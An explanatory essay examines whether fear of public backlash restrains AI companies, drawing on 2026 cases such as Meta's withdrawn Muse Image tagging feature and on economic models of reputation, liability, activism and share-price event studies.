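# Reputational cost as an informal safety constraint on AI companies

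## What reputational cost is and how it could restrain an AI company

Reputational cost is what a company loses because customers, staff, investors, business partners or politicians think worse of it. It does not include fines or court-ordered damages. The prospect of such a loss can work as an informal safety constraint on companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), because a company that expects an outcry may hold back or alter a dangerous product even where no law requires it to. It is hard to know how often this happens, and how far anyone should rely on it in place of rules that a government can enforce.

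Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, faced both kinds of pressure in July 2026. On July 7 it released an image generator called Muse Image. One feature, which Meta had switched on for everybody by default, let people tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person's likeness into a new picture. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) described objections from privacy advocates and from people who represent celebrities. The actor Hannah Einbinder urged users to turn the feature off, and on July 9 so did SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union. Meta withdrew the feature on July 10, conceding that it had "missed the mark". The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026) does not mention any order from a regulator.

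In China that same month, ByteDance and Alibaba removed a popular product because of a new law. Their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, had let users build AI characters to talk to, some of them modelled on dead relatives or imagined lovers. According to Caixin's *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026), both companies told users on July 4 that the characters would be removed on July 15, when national rules on human-like AI services took effect. Many users were furious. One told Fortune (2026) that it felt like parents forcing a couple apart. Lv (2026) reports in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* that others argued the companies could have checked users' identities instead of closing the service. The companies closed it anyway. Public anger had pushed Meta towards caution, but the angriest users in China wanted the product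 kept.

### Rules, promises, backlash and stigma

A formal rule is a law, licence, regulator's order or court judgment that a public authority can enforce. The Chinese measures qualify because regulators can summon a company's legal representative, issue warnings, suspend the service and impose fines, and app stores can delist an offender, as Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* explains. The European Union also applied a formal rule on August 31, 2026, when it made ChatGPT the first chatbot on its list of digital services that face closer legal scrutiny, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026).

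A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes about its own conduct and can withdraw without breaking the law. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence of their long-term effectiveness. Because no regulator enforces such a promise, a company that breaks it risks mostly its reputation.

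Disapproval can also take the form of a backlash or a stigma. A backlash is a burst of public, customer or employee anger at a particular decision, like the one over Muse Image, and a company can often end it by reversing the decision. Stigma is lasting social disapproval of a whole line of business, such as arms makers in Japan and Germany long faced. In *A General Theory of Organizational Stigma*, Devers, Dewett and colleagues distinguish stigma from reputation, which is specific to one firm and which people use to estimate its quality and likely behaviour. When a firm is stigmatized, people see it as a member of a despised category and assume it has that category's faults. They also treat stigma as specific to a particular group of people, so a company's customers may shun it while its investors do not.

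When outsiders judge an industry as a whole, a careless company's scandal can hurt a careful company's reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes how a firm may be tempted to skimp on precautions and benefit from its competitors' higher standards if customers know the industry's reputation better than the quality of each product.

### Five ways a bad name costs money

Public anger harms a company only when someone acts on it by withholding something the company needs. Customers can withhold their money, but to do so over safety they have to learn that a product is dangerous or its maker reckless, and they need an acceptable alternative. Everyday faults are fairly easy to see. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points to widely available tests of how often chatbots invent facts, and to reviewers who document unreliable code. Rare, severe dangers are harder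 to see. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes will never discover that it could help a criminal attack a power grid, so journalists or researchers would have to tell them.

The quality of that reporting matters a great deal. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, simulated developers who choose whether to pay for safety and users who choose whether to adopt the product, with or without advice from the media. Users who follow an outlet that guesses at random adopt safe and unsafe products equally often, so the safe developer earns the same revenue as the unsafe one but makes less profit because it spent money on safety. Even accurate reporting does little if customers feel they cannot leave. A 20-year-old student quoted in Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* said she had to learn to use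 AI to compete for jobs, despite any ethical objections. The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT tested whether customers would leave.

A product can cause third-party harm, meaning harm to people who were never its customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of sexual images made with AI without the victim's consent. The victim has no subscription to cancel, so she has to persuade other people to care. The report adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is delayed, spread across many people or hard to trace.

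Employees are better placed than customers to notice trouble early because they may know a company's plans before it releases anything. They can argue with managers, refuse a task, resign or talk to a reporter. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) expect companies with a reputation for safety to attract the best talent more easily, which gives managers a reason to listen. But employees can only warn the public if they are free to speak. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had contract clauses that stopped departing employees from disparaging the company. It dropped them after the news site Vox exposed them in 2024. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues cite this as a case of press scrutiny leading to change inside a company.

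Investors and lenders act only if they notice a threat to the money they expect back. A lender who doubts that a company will keep its commitments can charge more interest or refuse the loan. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) lists more options for shareholders, who can complain to management, vote on resolutions, replace the board, sell their shares or sue. Reckless conduct need not trouble investors or lenders if it promises to be profitable and stays out of the news. Axios suggests that AI companies may regret their indifference to public dislike once they list on a stock exchange and have to show shareholders growing revenue every quarter.

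Reputational pressure could reach an AI developer through its business customers. A bank that builds its customer service on another company's AI model will take the complaints when the model misbehaves, so it has reason to inspect the model before signing and to leave if the developer becomes an embarrassment. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found that 72% of companies in the S&P 500 index list AI as a material risk (one that a reasonable investor would consider important), with damage to reputation named most often. In the economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), business customers bear costs when an AI model is unsafe, so they will pay more for access to a safer one, and the extra income gives the developer a reason to invest in safety. Competition among the business customers generally raises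 that investment further. The analysis assumes that these customers are all alike, but in practice they differ, as a hospital does from a maker of novelty apps.

Finally, politicians have to notice that voters care. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) describes a cycle familiar from cars and television, in which problems pile up, the public demands intervention and lawmakers respond with new rules. It cites a survey in which 72% of American adults had concerns about AI. Local politics can move faster than national law. Axios, citing CNBC figures, reported that 48 data center projects, together worth more than $150 billion, were blocked or delayed in 2025. A $6 billion project in Missouri came to a halt after voters threw out half the city council over it.

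Worry may not turn into law so readily. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares how the United States, Colombia and Australia consulted their citizens about AI and argues that policymakers are not really listening. Technology firms have also used their political influence against AI regulation in many countries. Unlike the other four channels, this one produces a formal rule if it works, which makes a company's fear of bad publicity hard to tell apart from its fear of the law.

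All five groups respond to what they can see, which affects the kind of safety work a company finds worth doing. Delaney and colleagues give the example of training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it less likely to insult users and so protects the company from embarrassment now. Methods for supervising future systems that people cannot easily check bring much less reputational benefit, because they are not yet developed enough to help with current products. A company guided only by its reputation would therefore prioritize preventing insults over developing these methods.

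### Five questions to ask of any case

Stories about companies that gave way to public pressure are easy to collect and easy to over-read. The same five questions help with each of them:

1. Did the company's conduct change, or only its wording?
2. Did the change come before anyone suffered harm, or after?
3. What did the episode cost the company?
4. How long did the change last?
5. Was a lawsuit or formal rule also at work?

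Restraint here means that a company avoids, delays, alters or withdraws a release. An apology or a new ethics page does not count, because companies sometimes adopt fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations and leave the underlying harm alone, as *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reports from earlier research. Meta's removal of the tagging feature counts as restraint, but only narrowly, because the company kept Muse Image itself, and PPC Land reported that advertisers would get access to the generator within weeks.

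Meta does less well on timing. The feature was live for three days, and *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), from the OECD's incident monitor, notes that withdrawing consent did not remove pictures the system had already made. Formal rules can also arrive late. Some users had been talking to their AI companions for two years by the time the Chinese measures took effect.

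The question about cost distinguishes anger at a company from loss to the company. A union's statement may get a day of news coverage and cost the company nothing if users stay and advertisers keep buying. A company that learns this will be less afraid of criticism next time.

How long a change lasts depends partly on who can end it. On July 2, 2024, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to suspend a privacy policy that allowed it to train AI on users' personal data, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day of non-compliance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*. Meta went further and switched off its generative AI tools in Brazil while it negotiated, NDTV reported. The authority lifted the order on August 30, after approving a plan under which Meta would notify users, rewrite its privacy notices and tell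 people about their right to object, as Digital Policy Alert recorded. The formal ban lasted only about eight weeks, but it ended on terms that the regulator had approved. By contrast, in its statement about Muse Image's tagging feature, Meta set no terms for bringing the feature back.

Bad publicity and legal pressure can also overlap. In June 2024, shortly before the Brazilian order, the campaign group Human Rights Watch reported that AI image tools drew on personal photographs of Brazilian children (Fortune, 2024), so the subject was already in the news when the authority acted. The Muse Image case looks more like a response to bad publicity alone, but an outsider cannot tell how much Meta's managers feared their users and how much they feared privacy regulators. When a lawsuit or official inquiry is under way, bad publicity is only part of the reason for a change, and often nobody can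 say how large a part.

### Restraint that leaves no trace

Even perfect answers to these questions would not show how often reputation restrains companies. That would require knowing what share of planned risky deployments (releases of AI systems that carry a serious chance of harm) companies abandon for fear of the public's reaction. If they abandon *D* and go ahead with *R*, that share is *D* / (*D* + *R*). Outsiders can see some of *R* but almost none of *D*, because companies seldom announce the risky plans they have dropped.

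Suppose one company considers 100 risky deployments, drops 90 because it fears an outcry and releases ten, of which five become scandals. A second company considers only ten, releases them all and also has five scandals. The public sees the same record at both companies, even though fear of an outcry stopped 90% of the first company's plans and none of the second's.

Counting scandals may make reputation look weaker than it is, because every scandal is a case where fear of scandal failed to prevent a release. The OECD's monitor could list Muse Image because Meta launched it. If Meta's managers had cancelled the tagging feature in June, there would have been no incident to list. A short list of scandals proves little, because it could mean that companies behave well for fear of scandal or that nobody has noticed the harm. Counting products that companies withdrew after an outcry is also biased,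 because it includes only the cases where pressure succeeded and omits those where the company waited until people lost interest.

Companies sometimes hold a system back publicly, but then they have a reason to advertise their caution. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a powerful new model to only a few selected partners. Sam Altman, chief executive of its rival OpenAI, dismissed Anthropic's warnings about AI as "fear-based marketing". Whether or not that was fair, the public is far more likely to learn about restraint that wins a company praise than about restraint whose disclosure would reveal an embarrassing plan.

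Delaney and colleagues met a similar obstacle when they studied what safety research AI companies do. They counted 80 published papers, but companies keep some of their work private, so the researchers also examined what each company stood to gain from each kind of research. Similarly, outsiders cannot count the releases that companies abandon, but they can work out when abandoning one would benefit a company and measure what companies lose when they misjudge the public.

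## What economic theory predicts about when reputation deters

Adam Smith noticed in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than many equally skilled workers, because customers had to trust them with precious metal. Klein and Leffler (1981) built a formal theory on the same idea in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. They argued that when no court can punish a seller for cheating, the seller will stay honest only if it earns a profit from its customers' trust and would lose that profit by betraying them.

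### Why trust has to be profitable

In Klein and Leffler's model, sellers care only about money. Buyers cannot judge quality before they buy, but they talk to one another so freely that a seller who cheats one of them loses all of them. Even under these conditions, which favor reputation, it fails to deter cheating if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product. At that price an honest seller earns no more than it could in some other trade, so it loses nothing when its customers leave, while selling a shoddy product at the same price brings a quick profit. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality they cannot check, so nobody makes the good product.

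A higher price solves the problem because it gives the honest seller a continuing profit. The seller stays honest as long as the present value of that profit (what the whole future stream is worth today) exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. At an interest rate of 5% per period, cheating pays only if it brings in more than 21 times the honest seller's profit in one period.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, also found that good products must sell for more than they cost, or sellers will cut quality before buyers catch on. An earlier version, Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, gives a formula for the extra amount:

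premium = *r* × (*c* − *c*₀)

Here *c* is the cost of making the good product, *c*₀ is the cost of making the worst product the law allows, and *r* is the interest rate over the time buyers take to notice a change. Suppose a careful product costs $100 to make and the worst legal version costs $60. If buyers notice after one period, at 5% interest per period, a premium of $2 is enough to deter the seller from switching to the worst version. If they take four periods to notice, the premium has to be about $8.60. If they have a one-in-ten chance of noticing in any period, it has to be $20. Shapiro mentions safety features as something buyers may fail to detect even after buying the product.

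A minimum standard lowers the premium needed to keep a company honest. If the law raised the cost of the worst legal version to $80, each of those premiums would halve, because a company that cheated would save only half as much. Formal rules can therefore help reputation deter cheating, even when they require much less than the best companies already do.

Although customers like price wars, the theory implies that one between AI developers would weaken reputation as a deterrent, because it would reduce the future profit that makes a good name worth protecting. Spending that a company can never recover strengthens the deterrent. An AI developer that lost its customers could rent its computers to somebody else, but it could not recover what it had spent on advertising its brand. Klein and Leffler therefore treat heavy advertising as a sign that a seller is likely to keep its promises.

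### The deterrence condition

Real customers do not hear about every lapse, and most of them stay when they do. A rough condition allows for both facts. Reputation deters a company from skipping a precaution or launching too early only if

*S* < *d* × *L* × *V*

where

- *S* is what the company gains by skipping the precaution or launching early;
- *d* is the chance that the lapse becomes public and people blame the company for it;
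- *L* is the share of future profit that the company then loses;
- *V* is the present value of that future profit.

In Klein and Leffler's market, the chance of exposure (*d*) and the share of future profit lost (*L*) both equal 1, because every customer finds out and leaves. A hypothetical AI company with future profit worth *V* = $200 billion might instead face a 25% chance of a scandal that would cost it 2% of that profit, or $4 billion. Its expected loss is $1 billion, so if launching ahead of a rival is worth $3 billion, it launches. Reputation alone would stop the launch only if the chance of exposure rose above 75% or the share of profit lost rose above 6%.

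Suppose the company also faces a fine of 3% of its $40 billion annual turnover, or $1.2 billion. A 50% chance of paying it adds $0.6 billion to the expected loss, bringing the total to $1.6 billion, still far below $3 billion. At the same odds, the fine would have to exceed 10% of turnover before the launch stopped being worthwhile.

A regulator with the power to block the release can stop it without imposing a penalty that outweighs the $3 billion. The company may want to launch as much as ever, but it cannot gain the advantage if the release is blocked. This only works if the regulator learns of the danger in time and is willing to act.

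Share-price studies provide some evidence on *L*, but *d* is harder to estimate, and deterrence depends on the managers' own estimate of it. Managers who are sure that nothing will go wrong, or that nobody will find out, will go ahead even if the true chance of a scandal is high.

### Dangers that customers cannot see or do not suffer

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while they worked at OpenAI. They concluded that AI companies have the same kinds of incentives to be careful as companies in other industries, but that these are weaker for AI companies. Their analysis mostly assumes that companies care only about profit. They do not believe this, since people who run and staff companies often care whom their products hurt, but the assumption lets them examine a kind of worst case.

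One reason is that buyers cannot inspect an AI system for dangers, just as airline passengers cannot inspect the software that flies the plane. They could wait and see how often the system fails, but that is a poor strategy if one failure could be catastrophic or irreversible. Askell and colleagues add that the developer may not know of the dangers either, because even experts find it hard to predict how a neural network will behave. A developer that has not found a flaw has little reason to fear its exposure.

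Published research fits this account. Of the 80 safety papers that Delaney and colleagues counted, 39% were about making better use of human feedback, which has benefits customers can see. None were about the risks that arise when AI systems interact with one another. Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to study those risks.

Reputation is also a weaker deterrent when a product harms people who didn't buy it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall of more than 8,000 vehicles with a possible brake fault. The fault endangered drivers, who might choose another make next time, but also pedestrians, who had bought nothing. With some AI products, the buyer and the victim are entirely different people. If a court buys biased software to predict whether defendants will reoffend, the defendants bear the harm. Products may also harm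 people not yet born, who cannot punish the company.

*L* in the condition may be close to zero for this kind of harm, even when the press reports it well. Microsoft asked governments to regulate facial recognition partly for this reason. Askell and colleagues argue that even a company that would prefer to prevent misuse may find safeguards too expensive if nobody can hold it liable and no rule binds its competitors.

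### When companies share a bad name

For reputation to deter a company, customers also have to know which company to blame. Klein and Leffler note that if buyers cannot tell which firm made a bad product, every firm in the industry loses future sales. Suppose the public blamed five AI companies equally for one company's lapse, and the total damage were still $4 billion. The careless company would bear only $0.8 billion of it, and at a 25% chance of exposure its expected loss would fall from $1 billion to $0.2 billion.

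In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1993) explains how such damage can last. In his model, outsiders observe a person's past conduct imperfectly, so they judge each member of a group partly by how the group has behaved. Tirole supposes that cheating becomes unusually profitable for a single period and that many members cheat. With their records damaged, they have less to lose, so they keep cheating after the temptation has passed. Outsiders cannot tell innocent newcomers from the old members, so they distrust them too. If the old members leave slowly enough, honesty earns the newcomers so little for so long that they also cheat, and the group stays corrupt even after the original cheaters have left.

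In this model, a single period of good behaviour does not undo the damage. Tirole presents this as an example, not a general law. Still, an AI company that entered the market just after a rival's disgrace could be in the same position as the newcomers, paying for precautions that earn it hardly any trust.

Tirole's theory also covers groups that police themselves. A car buyer doesn't know which worker fitted the brakes, but the manufacturer does, and it can fire a careless worker to protect the brand. An industry has no manager who can fire a careless company, though trade bodies sometimes come close. Askell and colleagues mention the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, and contrast it with the chemical industry's less successful scheme, Responsible Care. They suggest that the nuclear scheme may work better because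 a government regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties.

### Racing against a rival

A company deciding whether to be careful has to guess what its competitors will do. The following payoffs are invented and show what one of two companies earns, in billions of dollars:

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 10 | 2 |
| Company rushes | 12 | 5 |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns more by rushing. The same is true for the rival, so both rush and earn $5 billion each, although they would have earned $10 billion each if both had taken care. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem and argue that AI development could be one if being first is valuable enough.

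Now suppose that rushing carries an expected reputational cost of $2.5 billion. The bottom row falls to 9.5 and 2.5. Care is then better if the rival is careful (10 against 9.5), but rushing is still better if the rival rushes (2.5 against 2). The company will be careful only if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. A reputational cost above $3 billion would make care better whatever the rival does.

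Reputation is likely to be a weaker deterrent when both companies rush, because customers who dislike recklessness then have no careful company to move to, so fewer of them leave. Reputation works best against a company that is behaving worse than its competitors, and a race tends to make them all behave badly.

Askell and colleagues want companies to be able to see how carefully their rivals are working. They suggest that companies explain their release decisions, let visitors into their laboratories and pay outsiders to find flaws. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can also retaliate against a careless rival by becoming less careful themselves, which gives each of them a reason to be careful. But if AI advances very quickly, one release may matter so much that rivals never get the chance to retaliate.

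Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first is not always better, which weakens the argument. A later entrant can copy the pioneer's research, learn what customers want and wait for clearer rules, and some studies find that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. If so, *S* is smaller than a worried manager thinks. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they have not cut safety to nothing. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers together make unsafe products expensive.

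### Losses larger than the company

A company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a planned AI release has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected cost to society is $10 billion, but a company worth $500 billion has an expected loss of at most $0.5 billion. Spending $1 billion on a precaution that removed the danger would therefore benefit society but not the shareholders.

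Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put this cap into an equation. A company chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, so as to make the following sum as small as possible:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

The first term is the spending. In the second, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, which falls as the company spends more, *q* is the chance that somebody sues after one, and min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm *h* and the company's assets *y*. Once the harm exceeds the assets, greater harm doesn't change the total, so the $500 billion company has no more financial reason to prevent a $10 trillion disaster than a $1 trillion one.

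Shavell was writing about lawsuits, but the cap applies equally to reputation. A company bankrupted by damages has no future profit left for angry customers to take away. Adding the threat of a boycott to the threat of a lawsuit raises the chance that the company loses everything, but not the amount it can lose. Its managers may still dread a catastrophe for ordinary human reasons, and they would have to live through it like everyone else, but those motives don't depend on the company's reputation.

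### Where reputation fits beside liability and regulation

Governments can make a company pay for harm it has caused (liability) or tell it beforehand what precautions to take (regulation). *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the danger, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

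Liability works better than regulation when companies understand their own risks better than regulators do. In Shavell's earlier model, a regulator who cannot tell companies apart has to set a single standard based on the average risk, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Regulation works better when the harm would exceed a company's assets or when victims could not trace the harm to its source.

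Using both regulation and liability is often best. The threat of damages pushes the more dangerous companies beyond the legal minimum, so the regulator can set that minimum lower than it otherwise would. If the threat is too weak to push any company beyond the minimum, liability adds nothing.

Reputation is more like liability than regulation, because reputation and liability both leave the choice of precautions to the company, which usually knows most about them. Both are also weak when nobody can trace the harm to the company or when the company has little to lose. Reputational penalties are easier to trigger, because a newspaper can report harm without finding a plaintiff or convincing a judge. They are also much less exact, because customers leave according to how angry they are, while a court tries to match damages to the harm.

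Shavell's tests favor rules made in advance for the worst AI risks, because no company could pay for the damage, but his point about knowledge weighs against such rules. Askell and colleagues warn that regulating AI requires a detailed understanding of a technology whose dangers its own makers struggle to measure, and that badly designed rules can even increase the risk. The power to block a release looked effective in the invented example, but it works only if the regulator can recognize a dangerous system.

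### How activists put a price on harm to outsiders

Harm to third parties can become expensive for a company if somebody persuades its customers to care. *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (Baron, 2001) develops a theory of how activists do this. They press a firm directly to change its practices, and their influence comes from the possibility that the public will support them. *Private Politics* (Baron, 2003) explains that the politics is "private" because neither side relies on lawmakers or courts. Activists can raise *d* by publicizing a lapse and *L* by organizing customers to leave.

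Activists consider more than danger when choosing targets. Baron (2003), in *Going Head to Head*, a magazine article on boycotts, advises them to look for a simple moral issue that will attract the media and a company whose customers can easily buy elsewhere. Makers of machine tools, who sell to other businesses, are harder to hurt than makers of soft drinks. By these criteria, a popular chatbot is a better target than a little-known AI system inside a power company, even if the power company's system could do far more damage.

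Baron's best example is the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage facility that Shell's British company planned to sink at sea. On April 30, 1995, Greenpeace activists occupied it, accompanied by journalists. German television showed the protesters, and German drivers began to avoid Shell. Sales at its German stations fell by 20 to 30%, and by as much as 40% in some areas. Shell abandoned the plan before the end of June.

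Soon afterwards an article in the journal *Nature* concluded that sinking the Brent Spar would probably have done little environmental harm, and some scientists thought that dismantling it on land was riskier. Greenpeace had estimated that 5,000 tons of oil sludge remained on board, against Shell's figure of about 100 tons, and in September it apologized for the error. Shell stuck to its new plan anyway. The boycott had succeeded in changing Shell's plan, but the change may have been bad environmental policy. Public pressure on AI companies could easily be misdirected in a similar way, because a chatbot's shocking remark makes a better story than a security flaw that takes an expert to explain.

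Campaigns also fail, sometimes because the target has behaved well. In 1982 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson threatened the brewer Anheuser-Busch with a boycott over its dealings with black Americans. The company had black directors and managers, deposits in minority-owned banks and good relations with black leaders in its home city, and it sent a black vice president to hold press conferences wherever Jackson spoke. Jackson eventually backed down. The company's existing reputation had protected it, which gives other companies a reason to build one. But a good reputation also carries a risk. After BP presented itself as a green oil company, Greenpeace used that image to press it over its plans to drill in the Arctic. Critics can do the same to an AI company that advertises its caution.

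Campaigners can also partly offset the effects of a shared bad reputation by singling out one company. In 2001 they called for a boycott of Esso, Exxon Mobil's European brand, because Exxon would not accept that burning oil caused global warming. Their website contrasted Exxon with companies such as BP that had accepted it. This gave drivers who had thought all oil companies equally bad a reason to prefer one filling station to another.

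Baron suspects that most boycotts fail, but he compares the threat of a boycott to the American president's veto, which matters even when unused because Congress rewrites bills to avoid it.

### What reputation can do that law cannot

The best argument for relying on reputation begins with its speed. Shell gave way within two months, and Meta withdrew its tagging feature after three days. Legislation would have taken much longer. Askell and colleagues worry that slow regulation will fall behind AI systems, and that strict national rules will drive companies abroad. Boycotts cross borders more easily than national rules do. German drivers, who had no vote in Britain, could still oppose a British decision by not buying Shell's fuel.

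Reputation can also deter conduct that no law covers yet, and some that no law could usefully describe. Klein and Leffler's example is the taste of a hamburger, which a customer can judge in one bite but a court would struggle to define. A chatbot that flatters a lonely user too much may be similar. A rule against excessive flattery would be hard to write, but the user's family might recognize it at once and complain.

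Reputation may not work as well when no law is in prospect. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by Egorov and Harstad, models a contest between a firm, activists who can boycott it and, in one version, a government that may regulate it. Without the government, activists keep up a costly boycott in the hope that the firm will regulate itself. With the government, the firm regulates itself to avoid a public rule, while activists boycott it to make such a rule more likely.

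## What scandals cost companies: share prices, incident records and company filings

Nobody can directly observe *L*, the share of future profit that a scandal costs a company, but a share price reflects what investors expect that profit to be. In an event study, economists measure how far a share price moves from its expected path when bad news breaks. They have long used this method to study fraud and pollution, and more recently failures of AI systems. Company filings also provide evidence, because American law requires listed companies to tell investors which risks could cause the company large financial losses.

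### How an event study works

Shares can fall on the day of a scandal simply because the whole market fell, so a researcher first has to estimate what they would have done without the news. Muktadir-Al-Mukit (2026), in *Signalling ESG Misconduct*, uses a standard formula:

*AR* = *R* − (*α* + *β* × *M*)

Here *R* is the share's actual return on a given day and *M* is the return of the whole market. *β* measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and *α* is its usual daily drift. *AR*, the abnormal return, is the part of *R* left after subtracting the drift and the market's effect. Muktadir-Al-Mukit estimates *α* and *β* from 250 trading days that end 50 trading days before the news, so the scandal is unlikely to distort them.

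Suppose a company has an *α* of 0.02% and a *β* of 1.2, and a newspaper exposes it on a Tuesday:

| | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +0.50% | +0.62% | +0.40% | −0.22% |
| Tuesday | −1.00% | −1.18% | −4.20% | −3.02% |
| Wednesday | +0.30% | +0.38% | −0.20% | −0.58% |

The last column adds up to a cumulative abnormal return of −3.82%. The window runs from Monday, in case the story leaked, to Wednesday, in case some investors reacted late. If the company was worth $50 billion, the news cost its shareholders about $1.9 billion.

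Some of that loss is what investors expect the company to pay in fines, damages and repairs. If that comes to $0.6 billion, the remaining $1.3 billion is the estimated reputational cost, and *L* is about 2.6%. Because researchers reach this figure by subtraction, errors in their other estimates carry over into it. If investors feared a much bigger fine than the researchers allowed for, the difference is wrongly counted as reputational cost.

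A single case is weak evidence, because a company's shares can easily move by 3% or 4% in three days for unrelated reasons. Researchers average many cases in the hope that the unrelated movements cancel out, and they discard cases where other important news came out at the same time. The method needs a share price, so it cannot measure what a scandal costs a privately held company.

### Fraud and pollution

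Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 companies that American authorities pursued for misrepresenting their finances between 1978 and 2002. On average, these companies lost 38% of their market value as the news came out. Of that loss, 24.5% was a correction to share prices that the false accounts had inflated, and 8.8% was expected legal penalties. Karpoff and colleagues attribute the remaining 66.6% to lost reputation, meaning that they expected investors, customers and suppliers to offer the company worse terms from then on.

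Two-thirds of 38% is about 25% of the company's value, which is a very large *L*. The reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties, and in 354 of the 585 cases the company itself paid no fine or civil settlement. For each dollar of inflated market value, a company lost that dollar when caught plus another $3.08, of which $2.71 was lost reputation.

The result for pollution was very different. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies which broke environmental laws also lost market value, but that the losses were similar in size to the legal penalties. The details come from a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova. The sample contained 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented penalties for 148. Shares fell by 1.69% on average when the press first reported an allegation. Lost reputation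 accounted for about 20.5% of the fall in value, an amount not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Even at face value, a fifth of a 1.69% fall is only about 0.35% of the company's value. That is too little to deter the hypothetical AI company with $200 billion of future profit, which can gain $3 billion by launching ahead of a rival. It would launch even if exposure were certain, because the scandal would cost it only $0.7 billion. If a scandal instead cost it 25% of that profit, as fraud does, a 6% chance of exposure would be enough to stop the launch.

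The usual explanation for the gap is that fraud cheats people who deal with the company and can withdraw their business, while pollution mostly harms outsiders. Two findings support this. In the fraud cases, the reputational loss was larger at companies that relied more on implicit contracts, or unwritten understandings that the company will treat people fairly. In the pollution cases, the fall in share value corresponded to the size of the eventual fine or damages and had no clear relation to the type of harm. If public disgust had driven the price, one would expect some kinds of harm to lower it more than others.

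The comparison is still far from a controlled experiment. The fraud sample includes only cases in which federal authorities took action, whereas the pollution cases came from reports in a single newspaper and included allegations. A company that falsifies its accounts is often hiding other problems, so when it is exposed, investors may also learn that its managers are incompetent or its products are selling badly. Karpoff and colleagues subtract the effect of correcting the accounts, but the share of the loss they attribute to reputation would still include the effect of any other bad news about the business.

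*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced the original pollution result and then repeated the analysis on more recent data. Share prices fell by less than before, and the reputational penalty was still insignificant on average. The newer data matter because, as Mirova points out, the original sample ends before social media and mainstream sustainable investing, either of which could have made a bad environmental record more expensive.

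Both results apply only to companies that got caught. For fraud, Karpoff and colleagues give what they call a very rough estimate of the chance of getting caught. There were about 40% as many enforcement actions as companies that corrected their published accounts, so if half of those corrections were innocent, the authorities caught about 80% of the guilty companies. AI has no equivalent of corrected accounts, so even a rough estimate of *d*, the chance that a lapse becomes public, is hard to make.

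### Everyday bad news

Most bad press concerns something less dramatic than a federal fraud case. Muktadir-Al-Mukit examined 44,859 news items about environmental, social and governance (ESG) misconduct at 2,309 US-listed companies between 2007 and 2020. Investors use the ESG label for everything from waste dumping to bribery. Share prices fell by an average of 0.08% over three days and 0.12% over seven. For the sample's average company, worth $74.82 billion, the seven-day fall came to $89.78 million.

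That amount is small compared with the company's value and tiny compared with the ordinary movement of its shares. After a quarter of the news items, the shares did more than 2% better than expected over the week. A manager usually couldn't tell from the share price what a single bad story had cost.

Share prices fell by an average of 0.22% over seven days after influential outlets reported serious incidents, but reports in minor outlets had no measurable effect. This fits the simulations by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, in which safe conduct was advantageous only if users had good information. Share prices fell by 0.20% after incidents that mattered to a company's finances, by the standards of a body that sets accounting guidelines for each industry, and by 0.07% after other incidents.

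These data also provide a second test of the idea that harm to third parties costs companies less. News about governance, which includes fraud and corruption, lowered share prices by up to 0.21%, while purely environmental news had a significant effect only when the incident was severe. This matches the pattern that Karpoff and colleagues found. But harm to local communities, which are often third parties, was one of the social issues that significantly lowered share prices. Muktadir-Al-Mukit does not separate expected legal costs from lost reputation, so investors may have been reacting to the risk of lawsuits from those communities.

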